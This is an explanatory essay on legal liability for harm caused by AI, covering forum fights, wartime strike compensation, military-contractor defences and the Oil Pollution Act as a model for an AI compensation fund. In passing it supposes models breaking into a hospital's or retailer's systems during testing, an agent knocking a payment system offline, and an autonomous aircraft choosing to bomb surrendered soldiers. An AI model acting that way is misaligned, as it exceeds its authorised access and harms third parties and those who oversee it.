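Keenan made Union Carbide accept the Indian courts' authority. He also required it to promise to pay any judgment that met basic standards of fairness, but an appeals court removed that condition because New York law already made such judgments enforceable. The appeals court also ruled that Union Carbide had to hand over evidence under the broad American rules only if India did the same.

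India claimed about $3.3 billion. In February 1989 its government settled for $470 million, about 14% of its claim. That averages roughly $820, before interest, for each of the more than 570,000 people who eventually received compensation. In 2023 India's highest court refused to make the company pay more.

Moving a case to another court can lower the settlement because each side bargains based on what it expects to happen at trial. An American trial would have offered the victims a jury, wide access to Union Carbide's documents, and possibly punitive damages. Suppose a company thinks it has an even chance of losing in either country, but expects to pay $3 billion if it loses in America and $600 million if it loses in India. Leaving aside legal costs, it would settle for up to $1.5 billion before the case moves and up to $300 million afterwards.

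These figures are invented, and the real offers changed less. Union Carbide offered $350 million while the cases were still in New York, which at 8% annual interest would have grown to about $440 million by the time of the settlement. But the company already had a good chance of getting the cases sent to India, and its offer probably reflected that. An American court would also have based lost earnings on Indian wages, and most of any difference would have come from damages for suffering and punitive damages.

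### Which obstacles an AI developer's victims would meet

The Cisco ruling matters most if a government uses an American model to commit abuses. If a foreign police force used the model to identify dissidents from their messages and then tortured them, the victims could no longer sue the developer under the Alien Tort Statute, even if its engineers had built the tool for that purpose. The ruling has little effect on accidents. If a model broke into a Nairobi hospital's computers during a test, the hospital would bring an ordinary tort claim and would have as much trouble as an American company recovering pure economic loss.

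The Kenyan case may be harder to repeat against a developer. Abrham can point to people in Nairobi who allegedly made the decisions he complains about. A developer that sells access to its model over the internet may have no staff, contractor or office in the victim's country. The victim would then have to argue that the developer's local customers, or the harm itself, give the court jurisdiction over the developer, and might later have to persuade an American judge of the same point.

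### An international scheme

Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that national liability law does not fit AI harm that crosses borders. In one of Tran's examples, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model, and the chatbot gives patients false information. The patients can probably sue the local company, but it is unsettled whether the developer owes them anything. The same fault could appear in every other product built on the model, in countries with different laws, standards of compensation and capacity to investigate.

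Tran looks for better designs in other fields. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an international programme compensated people in poorer countries for serious vaccine injuries, regardless of whether anyone was at fault. It could pay victims even where the courts were weak. Nuclear treaties make the plant's operator responsible and generally send all claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened.

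Tran draws four principles from these schemes and gives a drawback for each. Applied to the two lawsuits, they would have uneven effects:

| Principle | Drawback | Falun Gong plaintiffs | Meareg Amare's family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | May be unfair to companies and slow innovation | Little use without a right to sue | No need to prove careless moderation, but still a need to prove that the posts led to the killing |
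| A shared compensation fund | May run short, or use public money to protect private profits | Could pay without a trial, but would have to find that China tortured people | Could pay without a Kenyan judgment or its enforcement in California |
| Making one company responsible | That company may be unable to pay | Cisco was already the only corporate defendant | Would end the argument over whether Meta or its contractor answers for the moderators |
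| Sharing the risk between countries | Rival countries may not agree | China would probably refuse to join | Might pay even if Meta had no assets in Kenya |

The Cisco case only partly supports Tran's argument. The company, its engineers and its money were all in the United States, and an American court plainly had power over it. The plaintiffs lost because American law gave them no right to sue, and Congress could create one without a treaty. A no-fault fund is also a poor fit for deliberate persecution, since no-fault vaccine programmes compensate people for accidents.

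The Meta case fits the argument much better. The victim was in Ethiopia, the moderators were in Kenya, and the company that designed the algorithm was in California. But the nuclear model's rule that all claims go to the country where the harm happened could have hurt the victim's family. Their claim would have gone to Ethiopia, whose government was fighting in the war that led to the posts.

An international fund would not necessarily make compensation equal either. The vaccine programme based its payments partly on average income in the victim's country, so a death in a poor country brought a smaller payment than one in a richer country.

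Tran doubts that governments would agree on a scheme for AI. The United States and China are competing for economic and military advantage, neither wants to reveal much about its systems, and each has a reason to let people in other countries bear the risks. Nuclear liability treaties had similar gaps with less at stake. China joined neither of the two main treaties. Until the late 1980s, the two operated separately, so victims in a country that had joined one had no automatic right to compensation for an accident in a country that had joined the other.

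Tran therefore does not propose a particular institution. A smaller group of countries could start a fund without the United States and China, but most of the companies that would have to pay into it are based there. The members could charge foreign developers for access to their markets, much as the vaccine programme raised money through a small charge on each dose. A country like Kenya might struggle to do this alone, because a developer would lose little by leaving its market.

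## Civilians harmed in war

Abrham Meareg could choose between a court near where his father was killed and one near Meta, but relatives of a civilian killed in a military strike can rarely use either. The army is usually immune from suit, and a company that supplied its software may share some of that immunity, so the relatives depend largely on what the army chooses to give them.

### The Kabul drone strike

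On August 29, 2021, near the end of the American evacuation from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a car in Kabul, killing Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine of his relatives. Seven of the dead were children, the youngest aged two, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict (2021). Drones had followed the car for hours, and analysts mistook the bundles that men loaded into it for explosives (Nuhanovic Foundation, *Misidentified target causes deaths of innocent Kabul residents in U.S. drone strike*).

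There is no public evidence that AI chose the target. The strike is relevant because the family's case was about as strong as such a case can be. Ahmadi had no ties to the militants the Americans were targeting, and nobody disputed that the missile was American. Within three weeks the general in charge, Kenneth McKenzie, called the strike a "tragic mistake" and apologised. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, said public attention made this case different from many others in the war.

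McKenzie also said the United States was considering an ex gratia payment, which a government gives a victim without admitting that it owes anything. In October, Ahmadi's brother Emal was still asking why nobody had contacted the family, according to the Los Angeles Times' *An errant U.S. drone strike killed 10 members of their family* (2021). Days later, Pentagon officials discussed compensation and relocation in an online meeting, as The New Arab's *US offers compensation to families of civilians killed in Kabul drone strike* reports. An Air Force review found no breach of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

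Some of the survivors later moved to the United States. In Drop Site News' *Kabul Drone Strike Survivors Give First Interview in the U.S*, they said they had received no payment and were on food stamps. Their lawyers were still in confidential talks with the government.

Even a prompt payment might have been small. Congress lets the Pentagon spend up to $3 million a year on ex gratia payments, and victims cannot sue for them. After an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military paid about $6,000 for each death.

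Other families have received much more. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The United States later paid $150,000 or $300,000 for each Iranian victim, also ex gratia. Those families had the support of their government, which had sued the United States at the International Court of Justice.

### AI-supported targeting in Gaza

The Israeli military has said publicly that it uses an AI system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", to recommend targets quickly. Much less is certain about a second system, Lavender. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

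If both figures are right, Lavender marked up to 3,700 people by mistake, though the military may not have attacked all of them. The military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources. No public record appears to link a particular death to a particular recommendation, and a family would need that link to sue whoever built the system.

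The Associated Press reported in 2025 that the Israeli military used commercial models from two American developers, Microsoft and OpenAI, to sort through intelligence. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

### The school in Minab

The American use of AI in the 2026 war with Iran is better documented. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, a program that combines intelligence from many sources, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

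Maven included Anthropic's Claude, but accounts of what Claude did conflict. Air Force Times reports that Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times (2026) says Claude helped to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that Claude did not draw up target lists. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used Claude to select targets.

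On February 28, the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cites reports of at least 175 deaths, including about 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

The school building had once belonged to the naval base next door. The New York Times found that a fence had separated the two by 2016 and that satellite images showed a sports field and brightly painted walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as a military target, and officers at Central Command, which was running the war, used that record to set the missile's coordinates.

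The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry.

There is good evidence that the military used AI widely in the campaign, but no public evidence that AI put the school on the list. Officials told The New York Times that human error was the more likely cause. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* also cautions that the military did not necessarily use Maven for this attack. AI may have produced targets too fast for people to check them properly, but that is conjecture, and the false record was years older than the war. Some targeting experts think more automation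 could have helped, because software could compare each target with public maps and flag a school.

Investigators gave Central Command their findings in April, but it did not release them, according to Egypt Independent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that President Trump said he had not read the report and had seen nothing to make him believe the United States carried out the attack. The families were worse off than the Ahmadis because they did not have even an admission.

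### Why the families cannot sue the army

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. A state that breaks those laws owes full reparation, but normally to the other state, and an individual victim has no international court in which to demand it. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that one country's courts cannot hear damages claims against another country over its army's acts in war, even if those acts were war crimes.

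That leaves the attacking country's own courts. The United States can be sued only where Congress has allowed it. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows many suits over the carelessness of government employees, but several exceptions would each defeat a claim over Minab:

- The Act excludes claims "arising out of the combatant activities" of the armed forces in time of war.
- It excludes claims that arise in a foreign country.
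- It excludes claims over officials' use of their discretion, which covers many military decisions.

The Foreign Claims Act of 1942 lets the U.S. military compensate people abroad, usually up to $100,000, but it excludes harm from combat. A family can apply if an army truck hits a relative cycling near an American base, but not if a missile fired in combat kills her.

Israeli law similarly protects the state from claims over combat. Since 2014 it has also barred most claims by residents of Gaza, even for injuries outside combat, and Israel's highest court upheld that rule in 2022.

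### The contractor defence

A family could try to sue the company whose product the army used. The leading case is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine pilot drowned after his helicopter crashed into the sea, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards. The military had ordered one that opened outwards.

The U.S. Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for the design of military equipment if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers it knew about. Otherwise a jury could punish a company for building what the government ordered. The defence generally does not cover off-the-shelf equipment or features that the specifications did not address.

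Some lower courts went much further and rejected nearly all claims against contractors working under military command in a war zone. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this practice in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* in April 2026.

Fluor, a contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, was responsible for supervising Ahmad Nayeb, an Afghan worker who turned out to be a Taliban operative. Nayeb built a bomb with tools he did not need for his job. In November 2016 he walked around the base unescorted for nearly an hour, then killed five people. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and permanent brain injuries. The Army mainly blamed Fluor, which had broken a rule requiring someone to keep Nayeb in view.

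The Court voted six to three to let Hencely's negligence suit continue. State tort law gives way only when the conduct can fairly be treated as the military's own, and the military had never told Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised. Justice Alito objected in dissent that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the Army for clearing a former Taliban member to work there, so a jury would end up judging wartime decisions. A jury probably would, but under Alito's rule Hencely would have borne the harm from a mistake that the Army itself attributed to Fluor.

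The ruling matters to developers because an army will often buy much the same model as everyone else. *The Dual-Use AI Boom* points out that specifications for AI tend to describe what a system should achieve, not how it should work, and that the supplier usually understands its failures better than the military does. Both facts make the *Boyle* defence harder to use. Suppose an army uses a developer's model to suggest targets, and a strike hits a school:

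| What went wrong | Is the developer protected? |
|---|---|
| The army's records listed the school as a barracks, and the model repeated this | Probably, because the mistake was the army's |
| The army ordered the developer to remove a check for schools, after a warning about the danger | Probably, under *Boyle* |
| The army asked only for a certain accuracy, and the standard model invented the coordinates | Probably not |
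| The developer skipped tests that its contract required | Probably not, after *Hencely* |

The first row most resembles what investigators reportedly found in Minab. Even in the last two rows, a company that loses the defence could still win the case. Hencely was an American soldier suing an American company over a bombing the military never intended, whereas an Iranian family would be suing over a missile that officers meant to fire.

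After the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, relatives sued the makers of the ship's Aegis air defence system, alleging that a defective design had contributed to the mistake. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the federal appeals court for California rejected the claims against both the government and the companies. It reasoned that in combat nobody owes a duty of care to the people at whom authorised force is directed, even if the military picked the wrong target. *Hencely* weakens that ruling's protection for the companies, because a defect the military did not request is hardly its own decision. A court could still find that the developer owed the family no duty, or that the officer's decision to fire broke the link between the defect and the deaths. The government could also block the trial by refusing to release secret evidence.

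The developer's continuing control over its model might help a victim's case. Anthropic sued the Defense Department in 2026 after the department declared it a supply chain risk for refusing to allow certain military uses. According to Tech Policy Press, the department stressed the "privileged access" that developers keep to their models. A plaintiff could quote this to argue that the developer could notice and fix a fault after delivery, which the maker of a helicopter hatch often cannot do.

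Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicts that contractors will reconsider their prices because of *Hencely*. If a developer charges the army more to cover possible damages, riskier models will cost more, which gives the army a modest reason to choose safer ones. Congress could reverse the decision, an option listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026).

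### The lost verdict over Abu Ghraib

Civilians have won a verdict against a military contractor once, but they did not keep it. CACI, a Virginia company, supplied interrogators to Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Three Iraqis abused there sued in 2008 under both ordinary tort law and the Alien Tort Statute. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* explains that only the claims under the statute lasted until trial. In November 2024 a jury found that CACI had conspired in torture and other cruel treatment. It awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, for a total of $42 million.

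The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict in March 2026. After the Cisco ruling that June, it reversed itself in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026) and ordered the case dismissed. The men had argued that CACI's conduct corresponded to piracy, one of the few wrongs the statute still covers, but one judge answered that piracy means robbery at sea. Theirs was the only suit by post-9/11 torture victims to reach trial, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026).

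*The Dual-Use AI Boom* suggested that the earlier ruling could expose developers of targeting software to conspiracy claims. The Cisco ruling has since removed most of that risk, though *Hencely* has made ordinary tort claims against contractors somewhat more useful.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have asked a related question about blame. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, for reasons of its own. His argument has four premises:

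1. Fighting a war justly requires that somebody can fairly answer for the deaths.
2. The designers cannot, if they warned the army of the risks, because an autonomous machine makes choices that they neither control nor predict.
3. The commander cannot, because the machine chose the target.
4. The machine cannot, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons is wrong. He compares them to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control but are too young to bear full responsibility.

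Many critics reject the third premise. They argue that a commander who sends out a weapon knowing that it may do something terrible is responsible for taking that risk, as a driver is for setting off with bad brakes. This argument works when the risk was unreasonable. But if the weapon was more reliable than human soldiers, the commander may have been right to use it, and then there is still nobody to blame for a death it causes by mistake.

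Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that result in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). Engineers build bridges to a tolerable level of risk, and if a properly built one fails, we don't always insist that somebody did wrong. This gives us reason to doubt the first premise. But the people who use a bridge also benefit from it, while a family living near an enemy's target may gain nothing from the weapon.

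*Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) suggests that a senior officer could agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. That would give the officer a strong reason to be cautious, though agreeing to take the blame for an act is different from being guilty of it.

Sparrow's argument does not apply to the systems that armies are known to have used in Gaza and Iran, because people approved the strikes. The failure in Minab came from many people each doing a small part of the job badly. The Kabul strike suggests that a lack of blame is not unique to machines, since people made every decision and the Pentagon punished nobody.

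### War torts

States can compensate civilians without first establishing who is to blame. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it. In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, therefore argued that states should pay when an autonomous weapon does something that would seriously violate the laws of war, even if no person meant it to.

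Crootof's later article, *War Torts* (2022), extends her proposal beyond autonomous weapons. States would pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in war. Ordinary law already separates crimes from torts, so a careless driver can owe damages without going to prison. Crootof would apply the same distinction to armies.

The Ahmadis would then have a right to payment instead of having to hope for it. The families in Minab would have to show only whose missile hit the school, not what Claude did or which office kept the bad record. They would still need somewhere to bring the claim, such as an international commission. One such commission awarded about $52 billion for losses from Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait, but it would be much harder to make a victorious country pay. Iraq had lost the war, and the United Nations could take the money from Iraq's oil sales.

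War torts also raise a problem of fairness between the two sides. A country defending itself against an invasion would pay for the civilians it killed by accident, just as the invader would. An army that hid its weapons beside schools could also increase what its enemy owed, unless the rules made it share the cost.

### Paying for a death

One objection to both ex gratia payments and war torts is that they put a price on killing, so an army might pay $6,000 as a fee and carry on. Some evidence from ordinary life suggests that payments can have this effect. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) that more parents collected their children late after day-care centres in Haifa began fining them for it. But those parents chose to be late, whereas the Kabul strike was a mistake, and refusing to pay the Ahmadis would not have shown more respect for their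 dead.

How a government pays probably matters more than whether it pays. Ex gratia payments are voluntary, so the government that carried out the strike decides who deserves one, how much to offer and when, without having to admit wrongdoing. A war tort would give a victim's family a legal claim they could pursue against the government's wishes. For lawful strikes, however, the claim would not by itself establish wrongdoing, so a family that wanted the truth or a prosecution would also need an investigation. A state might also prefer to pay quietly for a war crime, which is a reason to keep criminal inquiries separate from compensation.

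The effect of compensation on an army's care depends partly on the amount. Suppose an army plans to strike 1,000 targets, and checking each against recent images costs $5,000, or $5 million in all. The checks would remove one school from the list and save 50 lives.

| Payment for each death | Money saved by the checks | Is that more than the $5m cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | No |
| $6,000, as in Kunduz | $300,000 | No |
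| $100,000 | $5 million | It breaks even |
| $300,000, the higher sum for the airliner | $15 million | Yes |

At the Kunduz rate, the deaths of 175 people in Minab would cost $1.05 million, which is less than the price of a Tomahawk.

Armies do not behave like companies, however. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson argues in *Making Government Pay* (2000) that governments respond to political consequences more than financial ones, because officials don't pay damages out of their own pockets. On the first day of a war, a commander may also care far more about how long checking takes than about how much it costs. Damages would probably have more effect if the command that ordered the strike paid them from its own budget.

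Liability could give an army a reason to acknowledge fewer civilian deaths, because it would owe money for each one it acknowledged. An independent body would therefore have to establish the facts.

The Kabul strike led to reform but not to payment. In 2022, after that strike and press investigations of others, the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, with new staff to carry it out. According to Amnesty International USA, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth slashed those programmes in 2025, the year before the missile hit the school in Minab.

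## Oil spills and other environmental harm

Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, an oil company that pollutes American waters owes money to fishermen, hotel owners and local governments it has never dealt with, even if it was careful. A public fund can pay them if the company does not. Armies, by contrast, largely decide for themselves whether to pay the families of civilians they kill by mistake.

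Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Until then, many people who lost money in a spill had little hope of recovering it. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), the US Supreme Court had barred most maritime claims for pure economic loss. Some courts made an exception for commercial fishermen, but a hotel that lost guests because of oil on a beach it did not own usually got nothing.

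### How the Oil Pollution Act works

The Act makes the "responsible party" strictly liable. This is the owner or operator of a ship, or the company that holds the lease or permit for an offshore well. The Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025) lists the only defences: an act of God, an act of war, and the conduct of certain third parties. Those third parties do not include the company's own contractors, so it cannot avoid liability by blaming the firm it hired to drill. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could not blame the security company that set up its tests.

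The responsible party must pay for the clean-up. It must also compensate people for profits and earnings they lose because of damage to property or natural resources, even if they did not own what the oil damaged. The Act does not cover injuries or deaths, so victims claim for those under other laws.

The statute caps what the company owes. In 2010, for example, the company responsible for an offshore well owed the full cost of the clean-up but at most $75 million for other damage. According to the statute's text on GovInfo, the company loses the cap if it caused the spill through gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety rule, or if it knows about the spill and fails to report it. A liability law for AI could copy the reporting rule, which would give developers a reason to disclose break-ins by their models promptly.

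Larger ships and offshore facilities must prove in advance that somebody can pay for a spill. The list of acceptable evidence, reproduced by FindLaw, includes insurance, a guarantee and a letter of credit. The basic amount for a well outside state waters is $35 million, according to CustomsMobile, and the government can demand up to $150 million if the risk justifies it.

Victims of a spill from a ship can claim directly against the insurer or other guarantor. PolicyRisk explains that victims of a spill from an offshore well can do so only if the company is insolvent or bankrupt. They are still better off than the pedestrian hit by a delivery robot, who in most US states must establish that the supermarket is liable before claiming against its insurer.

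Claimants normally ask the company for payment first. If it refuses or has not settled within 90 days, they can sue or claim from the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA)* (2010). The US Coast Guard runs the fund, which can spend up to $1.5 billion on one spill. The Coast Guard then tries to recover the money from the company.

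For most of its history, the fund's main income came from a tax on crude oil and imported petroleum products, most recently nine cents a barrel. The IRS confirmed that the tax expired on December 31, 2025, and The Tax Adviser still described it as expired in June 2026. The fund held $9.6 billion at the end of the 2024 financial year.

A fund like this can pay victims without giving the polluter a stronger reason to be careful. Suppose a driller with $500 million causes $10 billion of lost earnings through gross negligence. Ignoring the clean-up, the most the victims could collect is

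$0.5bn + $1.5bn = $2bn,

or 20% of their losses. The driller's own share, *s* in the earlier formula, is only 5%. The tax does not change that, because a careful driller and a reckless one pay the same nine cents. The reckless driller has more reason to take care only if it has enough money for the government to recover what the fund paid.

### What BP paid after Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico. The well, which BP was operating, leaked for 87 days and released more than 100 million gallons of oil. The Congressional Research Service puts the payments by BP and other companies at about $67 billion in 2018 dollars. The largest single agreement was BP's 2016 settlement with the federal government, five states and local governments:

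| What the money was for | Amount |
|---|---|
| Damage to natural resources | Up to $8.8 billion |
| Penalties under the Clean Water Act | $5.5 billion |
| Economic losses of the five states | $4.9 billion |
| Economic losses of local governments | Up to $1 billion |
| Other claims | Up to $0.6 billion |
| Total | Up to $20.8 billion |

The $75 million cap would have covered less than 1% of the damage to natural resources alone. BP said in 2010 that it would not rely on the cap, and a judge's 2014 finding of gross negligence would have removed it anyway.

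BP was also rich and under great political pressure. Within two months of the explosion, it had agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims. The federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund was hardly needed, so the disaster is good evidence that strict liability works against a wealthy company but weak evidence that the fund could cope with a large spill by a poor one.

Financial losses were harder to trace to the spill than the oil itself. A restaurant's revenue might have fallen because tourists stayed away from the beach or because of the recession. BP's 2012 settlement with private claimants largely replaced individual proof of causation with tests based on location and revenue. Businesses closest to the coast did not have to prove that the spill caused their losses, while many others had to show that their revenue had fallen and recovered in a particular pattern. BP later complained that it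 was paying for losses the spill had not caused, but a federal appeals court upheld the settlement.

The same method could work for some AI accidents. If a faulty agent took a payment system offline from noon until six, a court could presume that the fault caused the unusual losses of shops that relied on the system during those hours. The method would not work for fraud, because a court cannot tell from a victim's location and accounts whether the swindler used AI.

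### Damage that nobody owns

Under the Act, federal agencies, states and Native American tribes act as trustees who recover money for damage to natural resources on the public's behalf. Private individuals cannot claim for the death of wildlife such as pelicans. The trustees estimate the condition the coast would have been in without the spill, then claim for restoring it, for what the public lost in the meantime, and for the cost of the assessment. They must spend what they recover for the damage on restoring or replacing the damaged resources.

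Trustees can often measure the loss without putting a price on nature. Suppose oil kills 100 acres of marsh, which recover steadily over 10 years. On average half the marsh is missing, so the public loses

100 × 0.5 × 10 = 500 acre-years of marsh.

If each newly planted acre elsewhere provides 25 acre-years over its life, the company must pay for 500 ÷ 25 = 20 acres. Real assessments also give less weight to benefits that arrive later.

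In *Putting a Value on Injuries to Natural Assets*, Bishop and colleagues (2017) asked American households what they would pay to prevent another spill like BP's. The average household would pay at least $153, or about $17.2 billion nationally, roughly twice what the trustees obtained.

An AI trustee would need a shared resource that a model had damaged and a reliable record of its earlier condition. A public collection of free software might qualify. If a model filled it with malicious packages, a trustee could count them and claim the cost of removing them, even if no company owned the whole collection. Damage to trust in elections would be much harder to establish, because researchers disagree about how to measure trust and many things affect it. A government agency that claimed damages for changes in people's beliefs would also threaten free speech more than one that claimed damages for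 dead birds.

### Designing an AI version of the oil fund

Legal scholars have proposed using environmental law as a model for addressing harm caused by data. Dennis Hirsch, in *The Glass House Effect* (2014), compares leaks of personal data to oil spills and looks to the Oil Pollution Act for ways to prevent data leaks. Omri Ben-Shahar's *Data Pollution* (2019) argues that collecting personal data can harm people who never provided any, and considers remedies modelled on pollution law, including taxes. Unlike Tran's more recent paper, neither is mainly about AI models.

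Charging developers is possible because there are few large ones. If together they earned $100 billion a year, a 1% levy would raise $1 billion. But developers that publish their models may earn little from them, and a tax on the computing used for training would not cover small models or those trained abroad. The oil tax has a similar gap. The Congressional Research Service notes that the tax does not apply to crude oil from oil sands, although the fund can pay to clean it up.

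A levy also needs a harm for which the fund can sensibly pay:

| Harm | Can anyone measure it? | Can anyone trace it to a model? | Would a public trustee help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model under test breaks into a retailer | Yes, from repair bills and sales records | Usually, from the developer's records | Not much, because the retailer can claim for itself |
| A swindler uses an unknown model to write phishing emails | Yes, from bank records | Rarely | Not much, because each victim knows the loss |
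| An app turns a woman's photograph into a sexual image | The distress only roughly | Sometimes | Perhaps, if she cannot afford to sue |
| Fake news reports reduce trust in an election | Very poorly | Rarely | In theory, but it could threaten free speech |

A compensation fund would help the phishing victim most, because she has a clear loss and nobody to sue. But scammers wrote convincing emails long before chatbots existed, so the fund would have to either reject victims who could not show that AI was involved or pay for a great deal of fraud that had nothing to do with AI. Investigators can usually confirm that a bird has oil on it, but no reliable test shows whether a person or a model wrote an email, or which model it was.

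The Oil Pollution Act's rule on economic loss is the part most useful to the retailer. A similar law could cover the whole $7 million loss in the earlier example without a fund, since a large developer could pay that amount itself.

### Who may sue when harm is spread thinly

The Oil Pollution Act compensates for harm after a spill. Several other environmental laws contain a citizen-suit provision, which lets private people ask a court to stop a polluter from breaking the law. Plaintiffs must usually notify the government, and they cannot sue if the government is already diligently pursuing the violation in court. Penalties go mostly to the Treasury, and the plaintiffs get no compensation, although the court can make the polluter pay the plaintiffs' legal fees.

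People who sue over environmental harm in federal court need standing, which requires an actual injury of their own. *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) concerned American support for projects abroad that allegedly endangered rare animals. Two members of Defenders of Wildlife had visited the affected places and hoped to return some day to see Nile crocodiles and Asian elephants. The US Supreme Court held that this was not enough because neither had definite plans to return. It also held that Congress cannot let everyone sue merely because the government has broken the law.

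People who live near pollution can establish standing to sue much more easily. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a company had exceeded its limits for discharging mercury into a South Carolina river 489 times. The trial judge found no proven damage to the environment, but local people had stopped swimming and fishing there because they reasonably feared the pollution. The US Supreme Court held that this gave them standing, and that penalties paid to the government could remedy their injury by deterring further violations.

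Justice Scalia objected in his dissent that citizen suits give private people "the function of enforcing the law" (Fortune, 2026). Richard Lazarus, a law professor at Harvard, told Fortune that people who lost such cases with Scalia dissenting are now returning to a US Supreme Court closer to Scalia's views.

A citizen-suit provision for AI could let people sue a developer that had broken a safety rule, such as a duty to test a model before releasing it. But the Laidlaw plaintiffs had changed their habits because of pollution in a particular river. Someone who fears that a reckless release could lead to a catastrophe has roughly the same fear as everyone else, and a federal judge would probably find it too speculative. A hospital would have a better case if it could show that it had to buy extra security because a developer released a hacking model without testing it.

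### A citizen suit over xAI's turbines

The AI developer xAI is already defending a citizen suit, though over air pollution. It runs gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2, its data centre across the state line in Memphis, Tennessee. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and a subsidiary under the Clean Air Act for installing at least 27 turbines without permits.

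Earthjustice, one of the organisations representing the NAACP, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that the plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. It says the plant's turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which contribute to smog, as well as 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. These figures are estimates, not measurements. The NAACP complains that xAI had earlier run turbines without permits near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood of Memphis.

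xAI has a reasonable explanation for not getting permits. As Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports, Mississippi's regulator told the company in July 2025 that the turbines were exempt because they sat on trailers and would each stay for less than a year. On October 30, 2026, Judge Debra Brown accepted that the regulator had given xAI this advice but held that it did not bind her. She ruled that the turbines were not "mobile sources" exempt from permits, and refused to dismiss the case. She also held that the plaintiffs had a right to sue under the Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

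In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, the US Department of Justice asked to join the suit as a plaintiff and have it dismissed. It argued that the Constitution gives the executive branch control over enforcing federal law, and that the government relies on Grok for national security, according to E&E News' *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights*. The Harvard EELP's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits* calls this the first time the United States has joined a citizen suit against a private defendant to demand its dismissal.

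xAI supported the government on appeal by telling the court that the American military "relies on Grok for targeting operations", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). Brown ruled in October that the government could join the case but could not end it alone, as The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) reports. Days later the government asked her to declare that the suit could not continue over its objection (Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) describes the filing). If higher courts accept its argument, an administration that favours a company could protect it from every citizen suit under the Act.

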